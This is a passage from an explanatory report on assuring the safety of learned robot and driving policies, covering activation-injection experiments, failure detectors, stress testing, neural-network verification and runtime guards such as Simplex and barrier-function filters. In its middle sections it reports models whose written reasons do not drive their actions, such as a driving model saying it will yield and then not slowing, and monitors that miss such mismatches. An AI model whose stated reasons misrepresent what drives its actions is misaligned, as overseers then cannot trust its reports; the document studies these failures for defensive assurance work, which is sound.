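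They repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm running π₀.₅, using the tasks of putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. When they injected the block-stacking activations during the toy task, the arm reached for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When they injected the toy-task activations during block stacking, it reached for the toy in 18 of 26. Without injection, it switched tasks in none of 49 trials. They then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres and injected the recording again. In 50 of 50 trials the gripper closed at the object's old position, on the wrong block if one was there and otherwise on air.

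By those late layers, then, the network has turned its target into a position in the workspace, and nothing afterwards corrects it. If the earlier layers supply an out-of-date position, the arm goes there, which explains how a gripper can close on air while the object is in plain view.

But the experiment does not show that the earlier layers supply out-of-date positions. The overwritten layers are at or near the end of an 18-layer action expert, so little computation remains after them to respond to the new scene. Even a well-designed conventional robot would reach for the old position if someone replaced the coordinates its vision software sends to the motion controller with old ones. That robot is reliable because it works out new coordinates when the object moves. The UR10e did this too, since without injection it reached for the moved object. In LIBERO-PRO, π₀.₅ often failed to do so.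 The perturbation tests therefore show whether a policy fails to respond when an object moves, while injection helps to locate where in the network an error becomes a movement.

Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that the positions might be relative to something in the scene rather than to the workspace itself. Moving the whole simulated world at once would distinguish the two possibilities, but they did not try it.

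In their other interventions, injecting activations into the action expert sent robots to the wrong places, while injecting them into the part that processes images and language tended to make the robots stall. When the robot had received no instruction, editing the activations at the instruction's position restored the correct choice of goal in four of five designs. In networks where these parts are separate, the choice of goal and the details of the movement therefore seem to depend on different parts.

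### Detecting failures from internal features

If a network's features change before or during a failure, a program can use those changes to raise an alarm, even if nobody fully understands the network. In a November 2026 paper, Ahmed and colleagues recorded which named features were active, how long they stayed active and how often they switched on and off. They then fitted a formula that turns this history into a failure score.

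A detector's performance here is the probability that it scores a failed attempt higher than a successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. For π₀.₅ in simulation, the detector with named features reached 0.991, and a detector that used all the activations, without names, reached 0.988. The detector with named features caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for the other.

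Results on a real arm were much weaker. The scores were 0.70 for placing a pot and lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and neither was clearly better than guessing. The operator had stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings contained little of the failure. The best of the variants that the researchers had fixed in advance caught 8 of the 11 stove failures, with one false alarm.

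Because the features have names, the system can also suggest what went wrong. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If the feature for closing is active before the one for being near the bowl, the system reports an early decision to close. These diagnoses were far less accurate than the alarms, partly because the system's list of concepts did not cover every stage of a task. It named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and about a third of cases for π₀.₅.

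The alarms also came late for some purposes. In simulation, the median alarm for π₀.₅ came 10 steps after the failure began. That may be soon enough to save a bowl, but by then the tray-loading arm could already have trapped a hand.

### Reasons that help and reasons that are true

Some policies write their reasons in plain language, and reading these seems much easier than searching through activations. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call such reasoning functional if it improves the policy's performance and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action. The higher success rate of ECoT, the robot model that writes text before it moves, shows only that its reasoning is functional.

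In one of their examples, a fallen tree blocks a car's lane. The model writes that the next lane is clear and that the dashed line permits crossing, and then it changes lanes. If those reasons are faithful, the car should stay in its lane when someone removes the tree from the image. The way these models generate actions leaves room for a different process:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The model first writes the text z from the observation o, then produces the action a from both. Because o appears in the last term, the action can depend on the images directly, and the text may have no influence on it. In a completely faithful policy, the last term would be π(a | z), so the images could affect the action only through the text.

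Foutter and colleagues tested whether better driving comes with better reasons by comparing two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model from NVIDIA, on 200 samples. One version had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. A human annotator judged whether the two versions' reasons differed in substance and whether each matched the scene, and the researchers recorded which version planned a path closer to the human driver's. The extra training improved steering most reliably when it also improved the reasons. But the paths also improved in cases where neither version's reasons matched the scene or where the reasons got worse. The researchers call the link inconclusive, which is fair for a study of this size.

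### Why consistent reasons are not enough

Developers often check whether a policy's action agrees with its text. Foutter and colleagues proved that every faithful policy passes this kind of check, but that an unfaithful one can pass too.

They divide the text into a description of the scene, a justification, a chosen manoeuvre and the planned path. In a faithful policy, each part depends only on the one before it and must follow from it, so a perfect judge who compared them would find no contradictions. But a lack of contradictions does not show that a policy is faithful, because a network could compute its path straight from the images and separately write a text that fits. For example, the tray-loading arm could write "a hand is near the slot, so I will wait" and then wait because it detected something blue. Every statement would be true and consistent with the action, but the text would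 give the wrong reason.

A driving model called ORION seems to be a real case. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well driving models' reasons agreed with their actions, and separately tested whether altering the reasons changed the actions. ORION had the best agreement of any model tested, but its reasons had no causal effect on its actions. Alpamayo 1.5's reasons agreed less well with its actions but strongly influenced them, though how strongly depended on how conspicuous things were in the images. An assessor who only compared reasons with actions would have trusted ORION's reasons more than Alpamayo 1.5's.

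Foutter and colleagues nevertheless trained a policy to be more consistent, expecting this to help in rare situations. They built a critic, Pinocchio, that checks whether the parts of the reasoning fit together, and used its assessments as a reward. On about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany, 61.4% of the policy's outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths. The more consistent policy's average path error was nearly 4% higher.

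They then used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The new policy recognised the hazard and responded appropriately in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be chance, though the paper describes it as a 1.6-fold improvement. Both policies failed in more than nine scenes out of ten. In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo generated text saying that it would yield, then steered without slowing down. The version trained only on path accuracy generated text saying that it should slow down, but it sped up.

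### Comparing the stated reason with the planned path

Mismatches like these could serve as warnings. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested a monitor that compares Alpamayo 1.5's stated action with its planned path. They collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from simulated drives and judged the reasons before looking at the paths.

Fifty of the reasons, a third of the total, were unreliable. Most of these misdescribed the scene, for example by citing a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane, and seven recommended something unsafe. Reasons for routine driving were better than reasons for harder decisions. Yu and colleagues accepted 61 of 75 reasons for keeping to a lane, but only 16 of 42 for changing lanes and 3 of 8 for yielding. The planned path did not match 26 of the 100 reliable reasons.

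Mismatches can be hard to detect automatically. In one case, the model wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, and the car did move left relative to the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road curved right, the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the direction in which the car had been pointing. Yu and colleagues therefore gave each path's position relative to the lane to the language model that acted as judge. With the best judge, the monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs.

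Mismatched paths were unsafe more often than matched ones (seven of 26, compared with two of 74). The monitor with the best judge flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, along with 18 of the 91 safe ones. It could not be expected to catch the other two, because the planned path matched the text but was unsafe. These figures cover only reasons that human annotators had already picked out as reliable, which a monitor in a moving car would have to do itself.

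Speed is another obstacle. The car makes a new plan every tenth of a second, but the language models that write out their judgments took about 3 to 30 seconds. A model that only outputs probabilities kept up with the car or nearly did, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs.

For the tray-loading arm, the measured positions of the arm, tray and slot would take the place of the lane map. A program could stop the arm if the text reads "waiting" while the planned path enters the slot. But if the text reads "the slot is clear" when a bare hand is there, the path would match the text and the program would let the arm move.

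### What an assessor could claim today

These methods are better at refuting an explanation than at establishing one. If the maker says the arm follows its stated reasons, a single path that contradicts those reasons is a counterexample. If the maker says a certain feature makes the arm wait, and turning the feature up has no effect in any trial, the claim is probably wrong.

Successful interventions support only a narrow claim. The assessor could say that in version 1 of the policy, in the scenes tested, raising a certain group of activations makes the arm wait. It would be harder to show that the arm needs that group in order to wait. Grant and colleagues found that switching off one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the policy, probably because networks store the same information in several features. The arm might therefore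 still wait after the assessor had switched off the group.

An assessor can't assume that findings about one policy hold for another. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of LIBERO's Object tasks, π₀.₅ in 31.6% and SmolVLA in none. Grant and colleagues note that training a policy further for a new robot reshapes its internal representations, so earlier findings about the policy may no longer hold.

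A complete explanation of why the arm waits would need four things:

1. Evidence of which images raise the activations for a hand, including images of bare hands, gloves, rags and unfamiliar lighting.
2. Interventions showing that these activations make the arm wait, and that it moves when they are absent.
3. Evidence that no other part of the network can send the arm into the slot while they are high.
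4. A reason to expect all of this to hold in conditions that nobody has tested.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) points out that studies of internal features do not directly measure when a policy needs each of its inputs, or how an effect on one movement carries through to the end of the task. To measure these, researchers have to change the real inputs and follow the robot through whole rollouts, so examining the network doesn't replace perturbation tests.

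The light curtain's designer can supply all four in a short calculation and a wiring diagram. Nobody has supplied them for a VLA with billions of parameters, and the fourth is the hardest because it requires a general account of what the network will treat as a hand. The assessor can still use a partial explanation to decide what to test next. If the features that activate before the robot waits respond to blue, the assessor should immediately test a bare hand, then blue rags, blue trays and a worker in a blue shirt.

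## Searching for rare failures and proving limits on behaviour

Testers who choose changes themselves find only the failures they think to look for. A program can try millions of combinations of changes in simulation, such as a bare hand that arrives late under a dim lamp. For a small enough network, a program can also prove that no input in a given range produces a forbidden output. Neither method requires anyone to know why the policy works, but both need a definition of failure that a program can check.

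### Writing a rule that a program can score

Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about how measured quantities change over time. It combines comparisons, such as "the distance is at least 0.3 metres", with "and", "or" and "not", and with timing terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program can score each run as well as pass or fail it. The score is positive if the run kept the rule and negative if the run broke it, and its size shows by how much.

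Suppose each cycle of the tray-loading arm lasts 20 seconds. Let d be the distance in metres between the arm and the nearest part of the worker, and v the arm's speed in metres per second. A possible rule is

always, from 0 to 20 seconds: d ≥ 0.3 or v ≤ 0.05

The "or" lets the worker reach past an arm that has stopped. The two comparisons have margins of d − 0.3 and 0.05 − v. For "or", the program takes the larger margin, and for "always", it takes the lowest result over the run.

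| Moment | d | v | d − 0.3 | 0.05 − v | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker stands back | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.50 |
| A hand approaches | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| The hand is near and the arm still moves | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| The arm has stopped | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If these are the critical moments, the run scores −0.10 and breaks the rule. If the hand had stayed 0.31 metres away at the third moment, the run would have scored 0.01. A pass-or-fail check would give that run the same result as one with half a metre to spare, but the score shows that a slightly different run might fail.

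Sakano and colleagues warn that scores from different rules are not comparable. Even this one rule combines a margin in metres with one in metres per second, so an engineer should rescale the two margins before relying on the size of the score.

Researchers scored runs of two learned policies, one for a racing game and one for a small mobile robot, and used the scores to guide retraining. The rate at which runs kept each rule rose by an average of 43.8% across six rules, but the worst violation became milder for only three of them. An assessor should therefore check the worst score as well as the average. The method scores only the runs it is given and does not search for rare ones.

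### Steering a simulator towards failures

Adaptive stress testing does look for them. A second learning program controls the policy's surroundings and tries to make the policy fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop, which for the arm would work like this:

1. An engineer defines a failure, such as a score below zero on the distance rule. The engineer also lists the disturbances the program may choose and how likely each one is. These might include when a hand arrives, how fast it moves, whether it wears a glove, how bright the lamps are and how noisy the cameras are.
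2. At each time step the program chooses disturbances, the simulator applies them, and the policy responds.
3. The simulator returns the probability of those disturbances and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The program receives a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts its choices to earn more in later runs.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the standard reward for adaptive stress testing. A run that ends in failure usually earns zero, and any other run receives a penalty equal to its distance from failure. Near misses therefore score better, which guides the search towards failure. The reward also gives higher scores to likely disturbances, because otherwise the search could succeed with unrealistic ones, such as blacking out every camera.

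Suppose the program finds two ways to make the arm strike a hand. Both require a bare hand, which occurs in one cycle in 100. The first also requires a failing lamp, which occurs in one cycle in 1,000, and the second requires an unusually fast reach, which occurs in one cycle in 20. If these conditions are independent, the first failure occurs in one cycle in 100,000 and the second in one in 2,000. At 1,000 cycles a day, the second would occur about once every two days, so the program should report it first.

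*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method's use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision in simulation, and the results became part of the system's certification case. In related work on aircraft, described by the Stanford AI Lab, the search had no access to the simulator's internal state and controlled events only through a random seed. An assessor could therefore use the method on a policy whose maker keeps its workings secret.

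The search is especially poor at finding failures caused by spurious cues. If the policy waits when it sees blue gloves, rather than hands, its distance scores with gloved hands won't reveal that a bare hand would be in danger. The program finds that failure only if it happens to try a bare hand, and it can try one only if an engineer put hand colour on the list.

Some failures are not the policy's fault. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, found many more unsafe runs with a search biased towards danger than with uniform sampling. For each unsafe run, they asked whether different actions could have kept the system safe. They define a fault as a decision that moves the system from a state where safety is still achievable to one where it may not be. For example, retraining the policy might help if the arm sped up while a hand was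 approaching. If a worker falls towards the arm faster than it can brake, the factory needs a barrier or a slower arm instead. The method needs a model with fully observable states, so it does not transfer directly to a policy that works from camera images.

### Turning the failures into a probability

The share of failures in a search is not a failure rate, because the program went looking for them. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

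weight = probability of the situation in service / probability of the situation in the test

Suppose the search shows that the arm sometimes strikes a bare hand reaching in just as the arm turns towards the slot. A bare hand reaches in at that moment in one factory cycle in 10,000. An engineer simulates 2,000 cycles, sets up this situation in half of them, and draws the other half at factory frequencies. A cycle with the dangerous situation gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and any other cycle gets about 2.

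If the arm strikes the hand in 50 of the 1,000 targeted runs and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is

(50 × 0.0002 + 0 × 2) / 2,000 = 0.000005

That is five strikes in a million cycles, or one every 200 days. Without targeting, the engineer would have needed 200,000 simulated cycles on average to see one strike.

The estimate is much better for the failure that the search found than for failures it missed. A single strike among the other 1,000 runs would have added 2/2,000 to the estimate, raising it about 200-fold. By the formula for clean trials, 1,000 runs without a strike rule out only rates above 0.3%. The engineer still needs about 3 million ordinary cycles without a strike to support a claim that the missed failures occur less than once in a million cycles, although a simulator can run them without endangering anyone.

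*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that mixes targeted and ordinary runs in this way. The article is from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems. The method uses a statistical model to estimate where safe behaviour turns into failure, and chooses new tests near that boundary. It then oversamples the dangerous region and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. In simulated tests of a cruise controller and a drone, it gave tighter bounds than ordinary random testing. Keeping some ordinary runs protects the estimate if the statistical model is wrong about where failures occur.

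### What the probability depends on

The estimated failure rate depends on the model of disturbances. If the model assumes that a worker reaches dangerously into the slot in one cycle in 10,000, but the true rate is one in 100, the arm in the example will strike a hand every two days instead of every 200. The simulation would not reveal the mistake. Someone has to record how workers reach into the slot, and repeat the measurement later, because workers may become less careful as they get used to the arm.

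The search can report failures that are caused only by flaws in the simulator, such as a "collision" with a hand that has passed through a solid tray. Engineers can catch these false failures by trying to reproduce them on the bench with a dummy hand. Missing a real failure is more dangerous. If the simulator leaves out glare, the search cannot find failures that glare causes, so engineers have nothing to reproduce on the bench.

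Some developers now use learned video models as simulators. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) warn in *No Free Checker* that a generated video can show a robot succeeding at a task it would fail in reality, which makes the policy look better than it is.

Testing requires a way to label each run as safe or unsafe. In an ordinary simulator, a program can read the exact positions of the arm and the hand, but on a real robot it has to estimate them from sensors. For this reason, Wan and colleagues' SafeManip, a set of temporal safety rules for robot arms, works only from simulator data.

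Wan and colleagues surveyed about 150 such judges, which they call verifiers. They compared the verifiers by availability (how few resources the verdicts take, and how early and often they come) and credibility (how informative a high score is about the task).

| Judge | Availability | What limits credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Costly and infrequent | People can be inconsistent, though they judge the intended task most directly |
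| A written rule | Cheap once the positions are known | The rule, the positions or the physical assumptions may be wrong |
| A separate neural network | Cheap and frequent, across many tasks | It may fail on runs unlike its training data |
| Signals from the robot's own model, such as uncertainty | Almost free | They describe the model, so a failure it does not recognise can score well |

Wan and colleagues conclude that credibility falls as availability rises. They argue this from how each family of judges works, without measuring all 150 judges on one scale. A distance rule in a simulator is a partial exception because it is exact and easy to compute, but how well it judges the real arm depends on the simulator's accuracy.

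Judges make errors far more often than one in a million. In one study that the survey cites, leading AI models counted a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Provael, a tool for attacking robot policies in simulation, uses a written rule to detect when a robot enters an unsafe region. The rule triggered in two of 50 runs without an attack. A judge that wrongly flagged 4% of safe runs would produce about 40,000 false reports in a million simulated cycles. Strikes that a judge misses are worse, because they are left out of the failure count.

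A judge's errors also matter more in a search than in ranking ordinary runs, where occasional errors tend to average out. Wan and colleagues point out that a policy trained to score well with a judge moves towards whatever that judge wrongly accepts. They propose scoring the same runs with a panel of judges not used in training, and reporting how many runs the original judge accepted but the panel rejected. For the arm, the assessor should also have people review a random sample of the runs labelled safe, since nobody would otherwise look at them again.

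### Proving a property for every input

A search can try only a finite number of inputs, however long it runs, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a range. In robotics, "verification" often means something weaker. Sakano and colleagues use it for scoring observed runs, and the verifiers in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) are neural networks with 250 million to 1 billion parameters that score possible actions. An assessor who reads that a policy is "verified" should ask what the maker means by it.

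A tiny invented network shows how a proof works. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose two of them set the arm's speed v from the distance d to a hand:

v = ReLU(2d − 0.4) − ReLU(d − 0.3)

The claim is that v never exceeds 0.25 metres per second when d is between 0 and 0.3 metres. In that range d − 0.3 is never positive, so the second unit always outputs zero. If d is at most 0.2, the first unit also outputs zero and the arm stands still. If d is above 0.2, v equals 2d − 0.4, which is at most 0.2. These two cases cover every distance in the range, including those nobody tested. A stricter claim that v never exceeds 0.1 would be false, and a verifier could report d = 0.3 as a counterexample.

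A network with 300 ReLUs could have as many as 2³⁰⁰ such cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that breaks the property, and if it rules out every such input, the property holds. The search extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities. At first it lets some units violate the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only if repeated repairs fail. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

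Reluplex was applied to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and received five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scored five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

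For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved two properties, each stating that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The proofs took about 8 hours for one property and 3.5 hours for the other. Another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the remaining four. They also found a counterexample where one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, which was to be corrected by retraining.

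One result came from a mistake in the property being checked, which shows how hard it is to write the right one. The verifier found that 35 networks could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice even when the other aircraft was far away and slow. The engineers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

None of these proofs showed that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left proving that for later work. They also acknowledged that, because of rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, they could not fully guarantee that the verifier's answers were correct.

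### What tools can verify now

Verification has become much faster. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 of the ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Larger networks gave mixed results:

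| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | Property | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 5 | Advice meets a rule throughout a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 | 125 of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same under small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

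A network's size is therefore only one obstacle to proving limits on its behaviour. VGG16 is far larger than the transformers, but its verification problems concerned small changes to particular images. Transformers use more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the team that proposed the transformer problems had removed those that were easy to prove or refute.

VLAs combine the difficulties of size and attention, the operation that makes transformers harder to verify. π₀ has 3.3 billion parameters, about 24 times as many as VGG16 and more than 40,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. A VLA also acts repeatedly, and each movement changes the next image it receives, so a proof about one image would not show what happens over a whole rollout.

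A separate competition covers this loop between a network and its surroundings. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools applied to 12 problems, each of which pairs a small network with equations of motion. In one, a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. It must do so from every starting state in a narrow range, such as an initial speed between 30 and 30.2. Sasaki and colleagues state that verification still cannot handle the very large networks used in many real applications. A proof about the loop also depends on the equations of motion, much as a search depends on its simulator.

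The tools can be wrong. One set of 50 problems in the 2025 competition contained only false properties, each with a hidden counterexample, yet one tool reported proofs for 12 of them and another for 18. Because of rounding, some counterexamples also broke a property on one kind of computer but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to produce proofs that other software can check. Until then, an assessor should confirm an important result with a second tool.

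### Why "do not hit a person" is hard to prove

The distance rule for the arm uses d, but a VLA receives pixels. To prove that a VLA never moves towards a person, an engineer would have to specify which of all possible images contain a person, and where, and nobody can write that specification.

Researchers get around this in two main ways in the competition problems. Some problems start from a recorded image and allow small changes, so a proof might cover every image in which no colour value differs from the recording by more than 1/255. But a bare hand differs from a blue glove by far more than that, so a proof based on an image of a gloved hand would not cover a bare one. Other problems let the camera move, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is much less than it would move if a worker bumped it.

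The other way is to join the network to an image generator. In one problem, a generator produces an image of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers representing the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the true distance. Three tools settled all 21 of these problems. For the arm, an engineer could use this approach to state a rule in terms of the hand's distance instead of pixels. But the proof would cover only images that the generator can produce. If every hand in the generator's training data wore a blue glove, a proof that the arm waits for hands might cover only gloved ones.

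The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failures. The formula for clean trials does not answer it, because a search does not draw its runs independently at the frequencies found in service. The assessor can at least test the search. The maker could deliberately train a policy to wait only for blue gloves and check whether the search finds this flaw within the same number of runs. If it doesn't, finding no failures in the real policy is weak evidence that it is safe.

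Proofs are most useful for rules about a few measured quantities. The rule "If the scanner detects anything within 0.6 metres, cut power to the motors" involves one distance and one switch, and an engineer can verify it without knowing anything about the policy. The proof covers a device that limits the policy, and the assessor still has to show that the scanner detects hands and that the arm stops in time.

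## Limiting what the policy can do while it runs

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two perspectives on assurance, the work of producing justified confidence that a system meets its safety claims. The trustworthiness perspective seeks that confidence in the learned component itself, through careful training, testing and examination. The dependability perspective trusts the learned component as little as possible and relies on guards, simpler parts that check its behaviour and override it when necessary. A scanner that cuts power to the motors is an example of this second approach.

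Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards because they think nobody understands neural networks well enough to show that the networks contain few faults. They accept that real systems will often combine the two perspectives. Engineers have long used similar methods to put bought-in software of uncertain quality into critical systems.

A guard reduces what the assessor has to show about the policy itself. Suppose that without the guard, the policy would strike or trap the worker in one cycle out of 100, and that the guard fails to prevent this in one of every 10,000 such cases. The arm then harms the worker in one cycle in a million, as the claim requires. By the formula for clean trials, about 300 cycles without an error would support the figure for the policy. Supporting the figure for the guard by testing alone would take about 30,000 staged emergencies, but engineers can also analyse the guard's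 design.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers do not have to verify a guard again when the controller behind it changes. If the maker retrains the policy, the assessor only has to measure how often the new version needs the guard. But multiplying that rate by the guard's failure rate gives the wrong answer if the same conditions defeat both the policy and the guard. If low sun dazzles the policy's cameras and the guard's sensor together, the guard may fail in far more than one in 10,000 of the cycles that need it.

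### The Simplex design

The best-known design for such a guard is Simplex, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. For the tray-loading arm, it would work like this:

1. The learned policy proposes a movement.
2. A run-time monitor measures the arm's position and speed and the distance to the nearest person.
3. A switching rule checks whether the arm could still stop in time if it followed the policy until the next check.
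4. If it could, the arm makes the proposed movement. If not, a fallback controller takes over and brings the arm to rest.
5. When the danger has passed, the policy regains control.

The rule has to look ahead because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit it yet but can no longer avoid it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the fallback controller can still keep the system safe from there. The switch must happen while the state is still recoverable. Because the monitor checks only at intervals, engineers also add a margin for how far things could move before the next check.

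The policy has to know how to load a tray, while the fallback controller only has to keep the arm safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. Because of it, engineers can verify the fallback controller even though they cannot verify the policy.

Some designs don't need a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace that verification. In their simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. Wan and colleagues describe a related method for planning a robot's path, in which every plan ends with the robot braking to a stop. If no new plan passes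 the check, the robot finishes the last plan that did.

These limits work only if the guard runs in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that a fault in the operating system can crash the fallback controller or the switching rule, leaving the system unprotected. The arm's guard should therefore run on its own hardware, with brakes that engage if the guard's signal stops.

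### When the arm has to brake

The light curtain's distance allowed only for the movement of the hand, but a moving arm also closes the gap. Suppose the arm moves towards the worker at speed v while a hand approaches at speed w. The guard takes a time r to measure the distance and apply the brakes, which then slow the arm at a rate a. Before the arm stops, the gap shrinks by

(v + w)r + v²/(2a) + wv/a

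The first term is the distance the arm and hand cover before the brakes act. The second is the arm's braking distance, and the third is how far the hand moves while the arm brakes.

Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 metres a second and a person's hand moves towards it at 2 metres a second. The guard reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the brakes slow the arm by 2.5 metres a second every second. The arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, during which the hand covers 60 cm and the arm covers 10 cm. If the monitor checks 50 times a second, the gap can shrink by another 5 cm between checks, so the arm must start braking whenever a hand is within 75 cm.

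| Arm speed | Time to stop | Hand moves | Arm moves | Margin for one check | Brake within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m/s | 0.30 s | 60.0 cm | 10.0 cm | 5.0 cm | 75.0 cm |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.20 s | 40.0 cm | 3.8 cm | 4.5 cm | 48.3 cm |
| 0.10 m/s | 0.14 s | 28.0 cm | 1.2 cm | 4.2 cm | 33.4 cm |

The arm's speed therefore determines how useful it is beside a person. If the worker's hands are usually 60 cm away, an arm running at full speed would stop repeatedly, but at half speed it could work steadily. A sensible guard slows the arm as a hand approaches and stops it only if the hand comes even closer.

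Like the light curtain's calculation, this one is a design rationale, and it holds even if there is no such rationale for the policy. If the sensor takes 0.1 seconds longer than its maker specified, the arm needs another 25 cm.

If the policy regains control as soon as the hand is 76 cm away, it may immediately move the arm close enough to trigger the brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such rapid switching can wear out motors. To prevent it, the fallback controller can stay in control until a separate condition holds, such as the hand having been more than a metre away for a second. The stop may also have left the arm in a position that appears in none of the demonstrations, so the policy may be less reliable just after an intervention than before it.

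### Changing a command as little as possible

Full braking is a crude response to a command that is only slightly too fast. A safety filter instead replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the system is safely inside its limits, zero at the boundary and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

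dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large but requires it to level off as it nears zero, so a system that starts inside the boundary stays inside.

Suppose the arm moves straight towards a fixed machine and must stay at least 10 cm from it. If d is the distance in metres, then h = d − 0.1. If the filter sets the arm's speed u directly, h falls at the rate u, and the condition becomes

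u ≤ α(d − 0.1)

Suppose α is 1 per second and the policy commands a speed of 0.5 metres per second towards the machine. At a distance of 80 cm the limit is 0.7 metres per second, so the command passes unchanged. At 40 cm the filter reduces the speed to the limit of 0.3, and at 10 cm the limit is zero. The filter does not change commands to move away from the machine.

This version assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. With real brakes, the arm must also stay below the speed from which it can still stop in time, √(2a(d − 0.1)). For the brakes in the example, that speed is about 1.2 metres a second at a distance of 40 cm, well above the filter's limit of 0.3.

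If the hand approaches at speed w, the condition tightens to u ≤ α(d − 0.1) − w. With the hand 80 cm away and moving at 2 metres a second, the arm would have to retreat at 1.3 metres a second, which is faster than it can move. No available command satisfies the condition, so the guard should make sure the arm is at rest before the hand arrives, as in the braking calculation. Wan and colleagues describe a study by Thumm and Althoff that trained a policy in simulation with recorded human movements, using a guard that allowed an action only if the arm could stop completely before the person could enter its range. The guard also improved the learned policy, because serious collisions no longer cut training attempts short.

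Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters partly because filters act smoothly, avoiding the rapid switching of a simple Simplex guard. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists rapid switching as a drawback of filters and favors Simplex for systems with little computing power. Whether either one switches rapidly probably depends on how engineers implement it.

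Both designs need a model of how the system moves. When h is too hard to work out exactly, some researchers train a neural network to approximate it. Wan and colleagues warn that the safety proof does not automatically cover the approximation. Someone has to verify the network separately, and at least one set of experiments omitted that step.

### A guard that pilots were willing to leave on

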